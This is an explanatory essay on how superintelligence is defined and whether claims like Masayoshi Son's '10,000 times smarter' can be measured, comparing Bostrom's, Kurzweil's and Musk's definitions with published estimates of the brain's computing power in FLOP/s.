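# Defining Superintelligence as a Multiple of Human Intelligence

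## How superintelligence is defined, with and without a number

Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), means a machine intellect far above humans in virtually all cognitive domains. Writers disagree about how far above, and above which humans. Most use words such as "greatly" or "much", but Masayoshi Son, the founder and chief executive of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, uses a number. In *Realizing Artificial Super Intelligence (ASI) for the Evolution of Humanity*, a message to SoftBank's shareholders, Son (2024) described ASI as AI "ten thousand times more intelligent than human wisdom" and expected it in about ten years.

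Both investment and policy depend on phrases of this kind. SoftBank has committed about $65 billion to OpenAI, according to Swissinfo's *Masayoshi Son Calls AI Bubble Talk an 'Insult,' Delays Retiring*, and Son presents ASI as the purpose of such investments. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (30 November 2026), Constantin reported that two of OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, want AI companies to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards in place before each step up. Such an agreement would need a way to tell when a company has reached the next step.

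Son's claim is harder to check than the claim that a lorry carries 500 times as much as a person. The lorry claim is about mass, so a sceptic can ask which person is meant (a porter or an office worker?) and weigh both loads. Mass has a true zero, so "500 times" is meaningful, and it implies that the lorry can do in one trip what the person does in 500. Son's claim leaves the reader to work out nearly everything except the number: what the machine has 10,000 times as much of, who the reference human is (the person or group the machine is compared with), how much of the quantity that human has, and whether the quantity can be meaningfully multiplied. The date needs separate support, usually a trend that somebody expects to continue.

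### Definitions in words

The idea is much older than Son's number. In an essay published in 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that could far outdo "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". AI Myths' *Superintelligence is coming soon*, a guide meant to debunk popular beliefs about AI, quotes the passage but dates it to 1963.

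Good's definition compares the machine with the cleverest person at each intellectual activity and requires it to surpass them all. He set the bar there because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that met the definition would also surpass every human designer. It could then build a better machine, which could build a better one again, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The argument doesn't depend on any particular multiple of human intelligence, only on a machine that beats the best human designers by enough to keep the process going. It also requires less than the definition does, because a machine that surpassed every engineer but not every poet would fail the definition and might still set off the explosion.

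Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who did most to bring the word "superintelligence" into general use, has worded his definition in several ways. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998, republished 2006) defines it as an intellect that far surpasses even the most gifted people in nearly every field, from scientific creativity to wisdom and social skills. Bostrom left open what the intellect runs on. He excluded companies and the scientific community, arguing that they are not intellects and that they do many things worse than one person does. For example, nobody can hold a conversation with the scientific community.

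His book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines the term in two ways. In one place, a superintelligence is an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in "virtually all" domains. In another, which AI Myths quotes, superintelligences "greatly outperform the best current human minds across many very general cognitive domains". "Humans" in the first definition could mean ordinary adults, while the second requires outperforming the best minds, but in "many" domains rather than "virtually all". A system that beats the best mathematicians and programmers but cannot run a shop arguably qualifies under the second wording, but clearly does not under the 1998 one.

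The demand for breadth is justified because, if exceeding humans at one thing were enough, a pocket calculator would have counted as superintelligent decades ago. AI Myths points out that a drug-sniffing dog would also count.

Bostrom also distinguished three ways an intellect could be "super", which matters to anyone who wants to put a number on superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, a 2014 reading-group post on his book, summarises them. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster, so the outside world seems very slow to it. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. It improves by gaining members or organising them better, and it suits work that can be split into parts and done in parallel. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all, though it need not be faster or better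 than humans at what they can do. Bostrom compares this difference in quality to the gap between humans and other animals.

Speed and the number of members in a collective are easy to multiply, though a collective's results may not grow in proportion to its size. Quality is harder to multiply. *Superintelligence 5* illustrates the difference with the task of finding a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner. Ten people searching in parallel would find it only a little sooner than one, unless they had a clever way of dividing the search. It is unclear what a person with ten times the quality of mind would do, because there are different ways to improve a mind's quality and no obvious way to multiply any of them by a given factor.

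Bostrom thought each form could eventually produce the other two, since a fast enough mind could, for instance, design a better one. On that view, all three forms could eventually do the same things. The distinction still matters for a multiple, because a multiple describes a machine at a particular moment, when a fast mind and a deep one can do different things.

Bostrom also uses the term "strong superintelligence", an idea that Son and others approach without naming it. In the chapter of *Superintelligence* on how quickly machines might pull ahead, he defines two baselines. The human baseline is a representative adult with the information sources and technical aids now available in developed countries. The civilisation baseline is the combined intellectual ability of all of present-day humanity. Strong superintelligence is vastly above the civilisation baseline, so the comparison is with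 some eight billion people, including their institutions and division of labour. A very large range of machines could exceed the best individual but not humanity as a whole, and these would be superintelligent under the 1998 wording without being strongly superintelligent.

These definitions don't specify how much "greatly" or "vastly" is. Two careful people could look at the same system and disagree about whether it was superintelligent, and neither could prove the other wrong. The argument for using a number is that a claim like "10,000 times" could be shown to be wrong, provided the number measures something.

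### Definitions by a multiple

Son was comparing computers with brains long before he spoke of 10,000 times, and he started by counting transistors, the tiny switches on a chip. In the long-range vision he presented to SoftBank shareholders in 2010, he reasoned that a transistor is either on or off and that brain cells have "exactly the same mechanism". The human cerebrum has about 30 billion cells, and he calculated that, on the trend of the time, a single chip would have more transistors than that by 2018. He added that he had done the same calculation twenty years earlier and got the same answer.

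SoftBank's (2015) slides carry the count further, from 3 billion transistors on a chip in 2010 to 30 billion in 2018 and 3 quadrillion in 2040, a millionfold rise in thirty years. The 2040 figure is 100,000 times the number of brain cells. The same slides show a bell curve of IQ, with the average person at 100, Albert Einstein at 190, Leonardo da Vinci at 205 and artificial intelligence at 10,000. These scores are doubtful, since Leonardo died nearly four centuries before anybody devised an intelligence test. The IQ scale also puts the machine at only 100 times an average person, and the slides do not explain how that multiple relates to the 100,000 from the transistor count.

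The transistor argument also overestimates the chip by matching transistors to neurons one for one, because a neuron has thousands of connections to other neurons and a transistor has only three terminals. The forecast of 30 billion transistors was roughly right. Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip released in 2020, had 54 billion, but it was not as clever as a person.

In February 2017 Son gave a speech on the same theme at Mobile World Congress, the phone industry's trade show in Barcelona, and the press reports of it conflict. Fortune's *SoftBank Predicts Big Things for ARM's Internet of Things Business* (2017), a Reuters story, gives a computer brain an IQ of 10,000, 100 times the human average of 100. Pressman (2017), in *Computers Will Be Smarter Than People In 30 Years, SoftBank CEO Says*, wrote in Fortune the same day that a computer would have an IQ "equal to 1,000 times the average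 human", which would be 100,000. The Reuters figure is almost certainly right, because the Japan Times (2017), Futurism and Sabin, in *There's a New Prediction for the Singularity*, all give 10,000, as do SoftBank's slides from fifteen months earlier. Total Telecom (2017) also gives 10,000, but reports that chips would have 30 times more transistors in thirty years, where the slides have a million times. The slides are therefore a safer source for Son's figures than the press reports.

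By October 2023, Son had dropped the IQ scale and was comparing AI with all of humanity. He told a SoftBank conference in Tokyo that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which most people use for a system about as capable as a person on most cognitive tasks, would arrive within ten years. Quartz carried the Associated Press's quotation, in which AGI will surpass "the total intelligence of humankind by 10 times". CNN (2023) ran a Reuters report that repeated this claim and added that ASI would follow in twenty years and surpass human intelligence by a factor of 10,000. Taylor (2023), in *Softbank's CEO says you'll end up like a mindless goldfish*, gave 2030 as the date for the tenfold AGI, three years before the end of the ten-year period in the other two accounts.

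If intelligence adds up from person to person, ten times humankind is the intelligence of about 80 billion people. An ASI with 10,000 times the intelligence of one person would be eight million times weaker than that, even though it would come ten years later. Either Son also meant the 10,000 as a multiple of all humanity, or he was not using the two numbers on the same scale. It is unclear from the reports which is true.

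Eight months later, in a June 2024 message, Son described a weaker AGI that "will only be as great as any human genius" and would not dramatically change how people live. AI News (2024) reported from that day's shareholder meeting that he expected AI to be one to ten times smarter than humans by 2030 and 10,000 times smarter by 2035. Quartz, drawing on CNBC, reported that AGI was three to five years away. Son's figure for ASI stayed at 10,000, but his figure for AGI fell from ten times the intelligence of humankind to at most ten times that of a person. Accounts of the meeting also differ on which humans ASI is compared with. *SoftBank's billionaire CEO says he was put on Earth* (Daniel, 2024) describes ASI as 10,000 times smarter than "even the most intelligent person on the planet", while Son himself wrote only "humans".

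In the 2024 message, Son described a network of AGI models that stimulate each other and so evolve faster, but he gave no calculation that produces the figure of 10,000. The figure may come from SoftBank's old figures for the number of transistors on a chip in 2018 and 2040. Assuming steady exponential growth between those years, the number reaches 10,000 times the 30 billion brain cells in about 2035, the year that AI News reported. This match may be chance. If it is not, "10,000 times smarter" began as the much less interesting claim that a chip would have 10,000 times as many transistors as the cerebrum has cells.

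In 2026 Son brought the date forward and gave a looser number. Asianet Newsable's *Masayoshi Son Believes Superintelligence May Arrive Sooner* reports a June interview with CNBC in which he expected superintelligence in around two years. He described a process in which each model builds the next, and the result is "exponentially smarter than all of us". 陳's *「超級智慧」即將到來！孫正義：AI正在設計OpenAI下一代模型*, a Chinese-language account of the interview, reports Son as saying that in 2024 he had really expected it in four years, but had said ten so as not to frighten people. He now thought that within two years AI would surpass humans in 70 to 80 per cent of fields of knowledge, and that in those fields it might be ten times as capable as an average person. That multiple is far below the earlier figure of 10,000.

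SoftBank's shareholder meeting came later the same month. Outlook Business, describing Son's view in its own words, wrote that he defines ASI as 10,000 times smarter than a person. In the remarks that Outlook Business and Swissinfo quote from the meeting, he promises to pursue ASI "all the way through" but gives no multiple. In October, an interviewer on a podcast from the investment firm Blackstone asked him directly about the 10,000 figure. According to *软银CEO孙正义最新访谈*, published by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, Son replied that however one defines it, AI a thousand times smarter was beyond doubt. He went from 10,000 to 1,000 in passing, which suggests that he uses these numbers to mean "enormously" and not as measurements.

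Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, has a larger number and much better working. AI Myths quotes his forecast that by 2045 humans will "multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" by merging with the machines they have made. The billion goes back to his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), where it counts calculations per second. Kurzweil took 10^16 calculations per second as enough to match one brain and rounded humanity up to 10^10 people, so that all human brains together come to 10^26. He then extended the falling price of computation to the mid-2040s, when he expected $1,000 to buy 10^26 calculations per second. If the world spends $10^12 a year on computers at that price, it buys

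(10^12 ÷ 10^3) × 10^26 = 10^35 calculations per second,

and 10^35 ÷ 10^26 is a billion. The quantity is therefore the computing power of the machines built in one year, and the reference human is everybody alive.

The great merit of that calculation is that a reader can dispute every term in it, beginning with the 10^16 calculations per second for a brain. Its weak point is that Kurzweil then equates "calculations per second" with "intelligence" without further argument. The comparison also shifts somewhat. The 2005 calculation compares new machines with all of humanity, while the line about merging concerns people's own intelligence with machines added to it. In 2024, when he published a sequel, Kurzweil spoke to *The Guardian* of a millionfold expansion by 2045, which kept the earlier date but made the multiple a thousand times smaller.

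Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, doesn't use a large number. He says AI will be smarter than all humans combined, so the multiple is anything above one and the reference human is the same as in Bostrom's civilisation baseline. Testing this claim requires a less precise scale than testing Son's, because the scale only has to show that AI is above the human total, not that it is 10,000 times higher. It still requires some way of combining the intelligence of eight billion people into one total, and Musk's posts on the subject don't give one. His predicted dates have moved both earlier and later. Taylor mentions an early warning that AI could be "vastly smarter" than any human as early as 2025. In March 2024 Musk wrote that AI would probably pass any single human in 2025 and all humans combined by 2029. That December he thought AI might pass all humans by 2027 or 2028. At the World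 Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 he gave the end of 2026 or 2027 for any single human, and 2030 or 2031 for humanity collectively.

| Claim | Multiple and quantity | Reference human | Expected by | Basis offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Son, 2017 | 100 times, in IQ points | Average person | 2047 | Transistors on a chip against brain cells |
| Son on AGI, 2023 | 10 times, "intelligence" | All humanity | 2033 (Taylor: 2030) | Recent progress in AI |
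| Son on ASI, 2023 | 10,000 times, "intelligence" | Unclear | 2043 | None reported |
| Son on ASI, 2024 | 10,000 times, "intelligence" | "Humans" (Daniel: the smartest person) | 2034 or 2035 | AGI models working as a network |
| Son, June 2026 interview | 10 times, in 70–80% of fields | Average person | 2028 | AI models that design their successors |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | A billion times, calculations per second | All humanity | 2045 | Falling price of computation |
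| Musk, 2024 to 2026 | More than 1, "smarter" | All humanity | Between 2027 and 2031 | No measure given |

Only Kurzweil's row and Son's first row give a measurable quantity, and multiplying an IQ score is questionable because the score shows where a person ranks among other people.

### Four readings of "10,000 times"

If Son is right, somebody will switch on a machine "10,000 times smarter than a person" in 2035. Even if "a person" means an ordinary adult, the kind of machine this would be depends on which quantity is multiplied by 10,000.

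If a factor of 10,000 refers to speed, the machine does a year's thinking in about 53 minutes and a forty-year career's thinking in a day and a half. Bostrom used the same factor in his book, where he wrote that a mind running 10,000 times faster than a biological brain could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Hardware does not obviously rule this out. According to the summary in *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom put the speed of electronic components at about ten million times that of neurons. But the outside world would not speed up, so waiting a day for a laboratory test would feel to the machine like waiting 27 years. The machine would also be limited to thoughts that an ordinary adult could have with enough time.

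A multiple of 10,000 can also be read as 10,000 copies of an ordinary mind working at ordinary speed. In one hour they do 10,000 hours of work, or about five working years, the same as a single machine running 10,000 times as fast. The two differ in when they deliver results. If a person takes a year to translate a novel and each system has 10,000 novels to translate, the fast machine finishes the first after 53 minutes and the last after a year, while the copies finish all 10,000 at the end of the year. If the task is forty years of research in which every step depends on the one before, the fast machine finishes the next day. The copies take forty years, because only one of them can work at a time.

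Real groups also lose some of their output to coordination. A commenter under *Superintelligence 5* reported that, by his own count, major discoveries per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably rose by about as much. Others replied that early scientists had already made the easy discoveries. The commenter had not published his count, so it is weak evidence, but on either explanation, 10,000 times as many researchers would make fewer than 10,000 times as many discoveries.

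Son himself sometimes talks about numbers of minds. In July 2026 he predicted 100 trillion AI agents by 2040, according to *"Yapay zekâ balonu" iddialarına rest*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ. That would be about 10,000 to 11,000 agents for each of the nine or ten billion people alive by then. A definition of ASI based on agents per person would at least use something that could be counted, but he did not connect the prediction with his definition in that report, and the match is probably a coincidence.

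The third reading is that the machine performs 10,000 times as many operations per second as a brain. This is closest to Kurzweil's method and to Son's old transistor counts. Nobody knows the brain's figure well, and published estimates differ by orders of magnitude. If one estimate is a thousand times another, a computer equal to 10,000 brains on the lower estimate equals ten on the higher. The same number of operations could also produce quite different machines. The owner could run one mind faster or many minds at once, as with the machines described above, or run one much larger model, whose abilities nobody can infer from the number of operations.

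The remaining measure is the test score. If an average adult scores 60 out of 100 on an exam, the best possible machine can score only 1.67 times as much. On an IQ scale, 10,000 times the average would be a score of one million, a hundred times the 10,000 on Son's own chart. A test with no maximum score, such as the number of problems solved in an hour, allows large multiples, but it mostly measures speed again. Another option is to count mistakes. Son does something similar when he writes that ASI could cut traffic accidents to a ten-thousandth of today's level. A machine that makes one error where a person makes 10,000 would be extremely useful, but it could still be slow, exist in a single copy, and know nothing that people don't already know.

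Son seems to want what Bostrom calls quality superintelligence, a mind that can do what humans cannot, but this does not follow from any of the four readings. In the same message, he writes of his father's death from cancer and his mother's stroke. He says that AGI might struggle to solve such diseases because it only substitutes for human intelligence, and he trusts that ASI, with 10,000 times human wisdom, could surely find a way. On the copies reading, ASI would add the equivalent of 10,000 ordinary adults to the problem, fewer than the more than 50,000 members of the American Association for Cancer Research.

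## Comparing a machine's computing power with the brain's

Saying that a machine has 10,000 times the computing power of a brain requires a figure for each. Chip makers publish the machine's figure in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations, such as additions or multiplications, that it does per second. The brain's figure has to be estimated, using a rule that converts the electrical and chemical signals between neurons into FLOP/s. Different rules have produced figures from about 10^12 to 10^43 FLOP/s.

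### Scaling up from the retina

One approach is to take a part of the brain that does a job computers can also do, see how much computing the job needs, and scale up. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, used the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Hans Moravec is a roboticist, and robot-vision programs already detected edges and movement much as the retina does. The retina reports on about a million points of the image, ten times a second. The programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching a retina would take

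10^6 points × 10 times a second × 100 instructions = 10^9 instructions per second.

The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so scaling up an estimate for the retina gives 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain. An instruction is not exactly a FLOP, but most writers ignore the difference because the estimates are so rough.

The result depends heavily on scaling by volume. *Robot Predictions Evolution* describes an earlier version in which Moravec scaled by the number of neurons and got 10^13. With his 1998 figures of 100 million neurons in the retina and 100 billion in the brain, the same rule would give only 10^12, because neurons are about a hundred times more densely packed in the retina than in the rest of the brain.

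Moravec also assumed very efficient software. His estimate allows 1,000 instructions a second per neuron, which he thought was probably too few to simulate a real one. He had in mind programs that reproduce what a group of a thousand neurons does together, without simulating each cell.

It is also unclear whether Moravec's programs did everything a retina does. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), the most thorough review of these estimates, mentions deep neural networks that predict how individual neurons fire, including cells in the retina. These networks use at least 10 million FLOP/s per cell. Moravec's figure works out at 1,000 instructions a second for each of the million cells that send the retina's output to the brain, so the networks use at least 10,000 times as much. They may use more computation than the task requires, and Carlsmith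 treats them as weak evidence.

### Counting synapses

The most common method starts from the synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. The estimator multiplies the number of synapses by the number of signals each carries per second, and then by the amount of computing that one signal is worth. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, took 10^11 neurons with 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal:

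10^11 × 5,000 × 100 × 5 = 2.5 × 10^17,

which he gave as 10^17 operations per second. He thought the true value could not be much higher but might be much lower, because the brain seems to use many neurons to do the work of one. Large groups often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise. He also argued that the retina is probably less wasteful than the cortex, since evolution has had more opportunity to optimise a simple task like finding edges. If so, Moravec's 10^14 is not too low.

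Kurzweil used the same method to reach 10^16, the figure behind his billionfold claim. He assumed 10^14 connections, each able to carry 200 signals a second. He also gave an upper bound of 10^19 for a simulation good enough to reproduce a particular person's personality, allowing 1,000 calculations for each signal.

Both men probably set the firing rate far too high. Recordings from living brains suggest that neurons usually fire between once every 100 seconds and ten times a second. The brain's energy supply also limits the rate. According to a 2003 paper by the neuroscientist Peter Lennie, which Carlsmith cites, an average of 1.8 spikes (the electrical pulses that neurons send) per neuron per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and an average of 13 would use more than the whole body does. Bostrom's 100 therefore cannot be the average, and replacing it with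 1 lowers his estimate from about 10^17 to about 10^15.

Carlsmith lists nine published estimates of this type, made between 1989 and 2017, which range from about 10^12 to 10^17. They differ mainly in the synapse counts and firing rates they use. They are not independent measurements, because they all assume that a signal crossing a synapse is equivalent to a small, fixed amount of computing, and an error in that assumption would make all nine wrong.

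### How much detail to copy

A signal crossing a synapse is also a chemical event involving many molecules, and anyone who thinks this chemistry matters will get a much higher figure. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Bostrom published a roadmap for whole brain emulation, which means copying a particular brain closely enough for the copy to behave like the original. They estimated the computing power needed at each level of detail. As Carlsmith reports, their estimates were about 10^15 FLOP/s for a model of the average activity of groups of neurons, 10^18 for one that tracks each neuron's spikes, 10^25 for one that follows the chemistry inside the cells (the "metabolome"), and 10^43 for one that follows the random behaviour of single molecules.

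Nobody knows which level of detail is the right one. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on brain emulation, the consensus was for a level between individual spikes and the metabolome. The computing power needed at those two levels differs by a factor of ten million, and the attendees were probably not typical of neuroscientists. Even one researcher's figures can differ enormously. Henry Markram, who led the Blue Brain project to simulate brain tissue, gave 10^18 FLOP/s for a very detailed simulation of the brain and later about 4 × 10^29 FLOP/s for a molecule-by-molecule simulation.

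Estimates can also rise without modeling the brain at the molecular level. Dettmers (2015), by a deep-learning researcher, estimated about 10^21 FLOP/s by counting computations that may happen in a neuron's branches before it fires.

The highest of these figures matter less for a claim about superintelligence than for a plan to copy a brain. A copy has to reproduce enough of how the brain works to behave like the original. A machine that only has to be good at the same tasks can leave out anything that doesn't affect the result.

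### Carlsmith's four methods

Carlsmith, a philosopher, wrote his report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. He asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any cognitive task that a human brain can do, given the right software, rather than how many it would take to copy a brain. He consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods.

His "mechanistic method" is a more careful version of counting synapses. He assumed 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, so 10^13 to 10^15 spikes cross synapses every second. At the low end, he allowed one FLOP for each crossing, because a spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by a certain amount, which a computer can model with one addition. At the high end, he allowed 100 FLOPs, which covers a published estimate of 40 for modeling how a synapse's effect rises and fades over 20 milliseconds and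 leaves a margin for other details the simple model omits. The result is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

A model of the brain must also compute when each neuron fires, and this could take more computation than modelling the synapses. If neurons are modelled as the very simple units used in artificial neural networks, computing their firing takes about 10^13 FLOP/s for the whole brain. With the Hodgkin–Huxley model, a classic set of equations for a neuron's electrical behaviour, it takes about 10^17. If every neuron needed the deep network that one research group trained to imitate a detailed model of a single cortical cell, the total would be about 10^21. Carlsmith thought that even Hodgkin–Huxley was probably more detailed than necessary, partly because simpler models predict real neurons' firing fairly well.

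He expected the computing needed for learning to fall within the same range, though he called it one of the largest uncertainties. He doubted that the brain's other signalling would add much. For example, glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, are about as numerous as neurons, so even if each needed as much computing as a neuron, the total would only about double.

The estimate depends heavily on when computing at a synapse is counted. Carlsmith counts it only when a spike arrives. Some simulations update every synapse every millisecond, whether or not a spike has arrived. That means 10^17 to 10^18 updates a second, which must then be multiplied by the number of FLOPs per update.

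The functional method applies Moravec's approach to the visual cortex as well as the retina. Carlsmith gave it less weight because nobody knows exactly what the visual cortex does or how far the retina resembles the rest of the brain. He took the visual cortex as weak evidence that the range of 10^13 to 10^17 isn't far too low.

The limit method sets an upper bound on the brain's computing power. Landauer's principle, a result in physics, gives the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. In 2016 Sandberg used this minimum and the brain's power consumption of about 20 watts to calculate that the brain could perform no more than about 2 × 10^22 irreversible operations per second. Carlsmith did not consider the method conclusive, but he thought it unlikely that the brain's work requires more computation than such limits allow.

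The communication method infers computing power from the amount of signalling within the brain, and he discussed it only briefly.

Overall, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match a human brain, and less than 10 per cent likely that more than 10^21 is needed. He warned, with good reason, that these were rough calculations in a science with no consensus. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986, but by 2020 nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. In 2017 the neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried their field's standard methods on a simulated microprocessor, of a type that engineers understand completely. The methods revealed interesting patterns but did not produce a useful account of how the chip processes information.

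Carlsmith estimates how many FLOP/s would probably be enough to do what a brain does, not the brain's "equivalent" in FLOP/s. He compares this with estimating how many bricks it takes to bridge a river where a bridge already stands. If the old bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 is enough, but a better engineer might need fewer. If the old bridge is steel, no definite number of bricks is equivalent to it until someone specifies what the bricks are supposed to do. A claim that a machine has "N times a brain's computing power" therefore means, at best, N times the amount that would probably be enough.

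### Speed, connections, communication and energy

FLOP/s is one of the measures that apply in some form to both brains and computers, and the others give very different multiples.

Machines compare most favorably with the brain on speed. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an If Anyone Builds It page that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, compares transistors, which switch billions of times a second, with neurons, which it says fire at most about a hundred times a second. The ratio is at least ten million, in line with Bostrom's figure. The page then cautiously assumes that doing the work of one spike takes a thousand transistor operations in sequence, and concludes that a machine could still think 10,000 times faster than a person, the same multiple that Son reaches by a different method.

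The calculation is about what physics allows, as its authors say, and doesn't describe any existing machine. It also leaves out the steps needed to determine whether a neuron fires, though they would be surprised if this took well over a thousand steps in sequence. Existing AI systems are far below this limit. A chatbot typically writes tens of words a second, while a person speaks two or three. The transistors are fast, but the model needs billions of operations for every word and must finish each word before starting the next.

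A brain makes up for slow parts by using many at once. With 10^14 synapses and one signal per second at each, it handles 10^14 signals a second. A processor that does three billion operations a second, one at a time, would need more than nine hours to process one second of these signals. AI chips avoid this delay by doing many thousands of operations in parallel, but their speed then depends on how well the work can be divided.

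Large language models have far fewer connections than the human brain. The nearest thing to a synapse in an artificial neural network is a parameter, an adjustable number that sets how strongly one unit influences another. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, and Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion. A human brain has about 100 to 1,000 trillion synapses, so by this count Kimi K2 is a thousandth to a hundredth the size of a brain. It can nevertheless answer questions on more subjects than any person could. Synapses and parameters may also not be comparable. Published estimates of how much one synapse stores range from a fraction of a bit to about five bits, while a parameter usually takes up eight or sixteen.

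Moravec estimated the brain's memory at 100 terabytes, assuming 10^14 synapses and one byte per synapse. He noticed that this gave the brain about one byte for every instruction per second, roughly the same ratio as in computers of the time. A detailed simulation can need much more memory. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich reported that storing all the synapses in his brain simulation would have required 10,000 terabytes. He did not have that much, so his program recomputed the simulated anatomy at every step.

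AI Impacts' *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* measured communication in traversed edges per second (TEPS), a supercomputer benchmark that counts how many connections in a network a machine can follow each second. It treated each signal crossing a synapse as one traversed edge and estimated the brain's performance at between 1.8 × 10^13 and 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS. The best supercomputer at the time, IBM's Sequoia, managed 2.3 × 10^13, so the brain was somewhere between roughly equal to it and about thirty times better. In arithmetic, however, Sequoia performed about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s, which is 16 times Carlsmith's middle figure of 10^15 for the brain.

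AI Impacts also offered a way to convert a measure of communication into FLOP/s. The two measures rose together in the few computers it compared, and if the same ratio holds in brains, a brain has a computing power of between 10^16 and about 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. But computers have that ratio because engineers chose it, and there is no particular reason for brains to share it.

Individual signals travel much faster in a machine than in the brain. *Superintelligence 5* gives Bostrom's figure of about two million times faster. However, this only compares signal speed along a single wire, and a network with very fast wires can still be bad at moving large amounts of data to where it is needed.

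Energy use is a poor measure of intelligence, because using more energy is a drawback. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, does about 10^15 FLOP/s and draws up to 700 watts, 35 times as much as a brain. Which of the two is more efficient depends on the estimate of the brain's computing power. If the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s, it does 35 times as much computing per watt as the chip, but if it does only 10^13, the chip is nearly three times as efficient as the brain.

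### How many brains are in a cluster?

In 2025 Musk's company xAI was running about 200,000 AI chips at its Colossus data centre in Memphis. At about 10^15 FLOP/s each, a cluster of that size can do

2 × 10^5 chips × 10^15 FLOP/s = 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s.

Dividing this by an estimate for one brain gives the multiple.

| Estimate | FLOP/s for one brain | Main assumption | Brains in the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
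| Carlsmith, low end | 10^13 | Few synapses, each carrying a spike every ten seconds, one FLOP per spike | 20 million |
| Moravec | 10^14 | The whole brain does as much work per unit of volume as the retina | 2 million |
| Carlsmith, middle | 10^15 | Judgement across all four methods | 200,000 |
| Kurzweil | 10^16 | Each connection carries 200 signals a second | 20,000 |
| Bostrom | 10^17 | Each synapse carries 100 signals a second, worth 5 operations each | 2,000 |
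| Sandberg and Bostrom, spikes | 10^18 | The machine must simulate every neuron's spikes | 200 |
| Dettmers | 10^21 | Much of the computing happens inside the neuron | 0.2 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, metabolome | 10^25 | The machine must simulate the cells' chemistry | 0.00002 |

Within Carlsmith's range alone, from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, the same cluster equals between 2,000 and 20 million brains. A company could change its multiple by a factor of up to 10,000 by choosing a different estimate from that range.

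Using the middle value of 10^15 for the brain, the cluster had twenty times the computing power that "10,000 times a human" requires, and 10,000 chips would have been enough. Yet at Davos the following January, Musk still forecast that AI would become smarter than any single human in the future. If "10,000 times" refers to computing power and 10^15 is about right, either superintelligence already existed and Musk had not recognized it, or this multiple does not define superintelligence.

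Somebody who wants to keep the definition can choose a higher figure for the brain. At 10^17, the cluster falls short of 10,000 brains, which would take a million chips. But a higher figure only postpones the problem. According to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, the computing used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year for the past decade. At that rate, a cluster would go from 2,000 brains to more than 10,000 in two years, regardless of what it was used for.

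Even 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s overstates the machine's speed in practice, because it is a peak rate and chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Carlsmith assumed that the computer has enough memory and can move data fast enough to keep every chip busy, so he warned against using his figures to decide whether a particular computer could match a person.

The cluster may also not be running any finished minds. A large part of an AI company's computing goes into training, which adjusts a model's parameters over a huge number of examples. Carlsmith's example is ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that needs about 10^10 FLOPs to classify one picture but needed about 10^19, a billion times as many, to train. While a cluster trains a new model, most of its 200,000 brains' worth of computing goes into developing a single mind that doesn't work yet.

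### Hardware as a condition for intelligence

Critics of hardware multiples object that operations per second measure a machine's capacity, not what the machine does with it. The Memphis cluster would have the same 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s whether it spent all year forecasting the weather or multiplying random numbers.

The objection has some historical support. By October 2005 IBM's Blue Gene/L, then the world's fastest supercomputer, had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second, more than twice Moravec's estimate for a brain. Bostrom noted this in a postscript to his paper and added that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. By 2020 Japan's Fugaku supercomputer could do about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, four times the top of Carlsmith's range, but like Blue Gene/L it was not a mind.

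Bostrom noted that whales and dolphins have much larger cortices than humans but lack human-level language and abstract thought. He suspected that a fairly small difference in how the brain works could explain this. If so, brain size doesn't account for something essential to intelligence, which fits the critics' point.

Defenders reply that hardware makes intelligence possible, even if it does not produce it. In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) argues that the growth of computing power sets the pace at which intelligent machines arrive. His evidence is that AI researchers worked for decades with about a million instructions per second, which he compares to the brain of an insect. Computers became cheaper over that time, but research budgets shrank about as fast, so researchers moved from machines costing $10 million in the 1960s to personal computers costing a few thousand dollars in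 the 1990s. When the machines improved, reaching more than 100 million instructions per second by 1997, programs began to read text and recognise speech, and robots drove themselves across the country.

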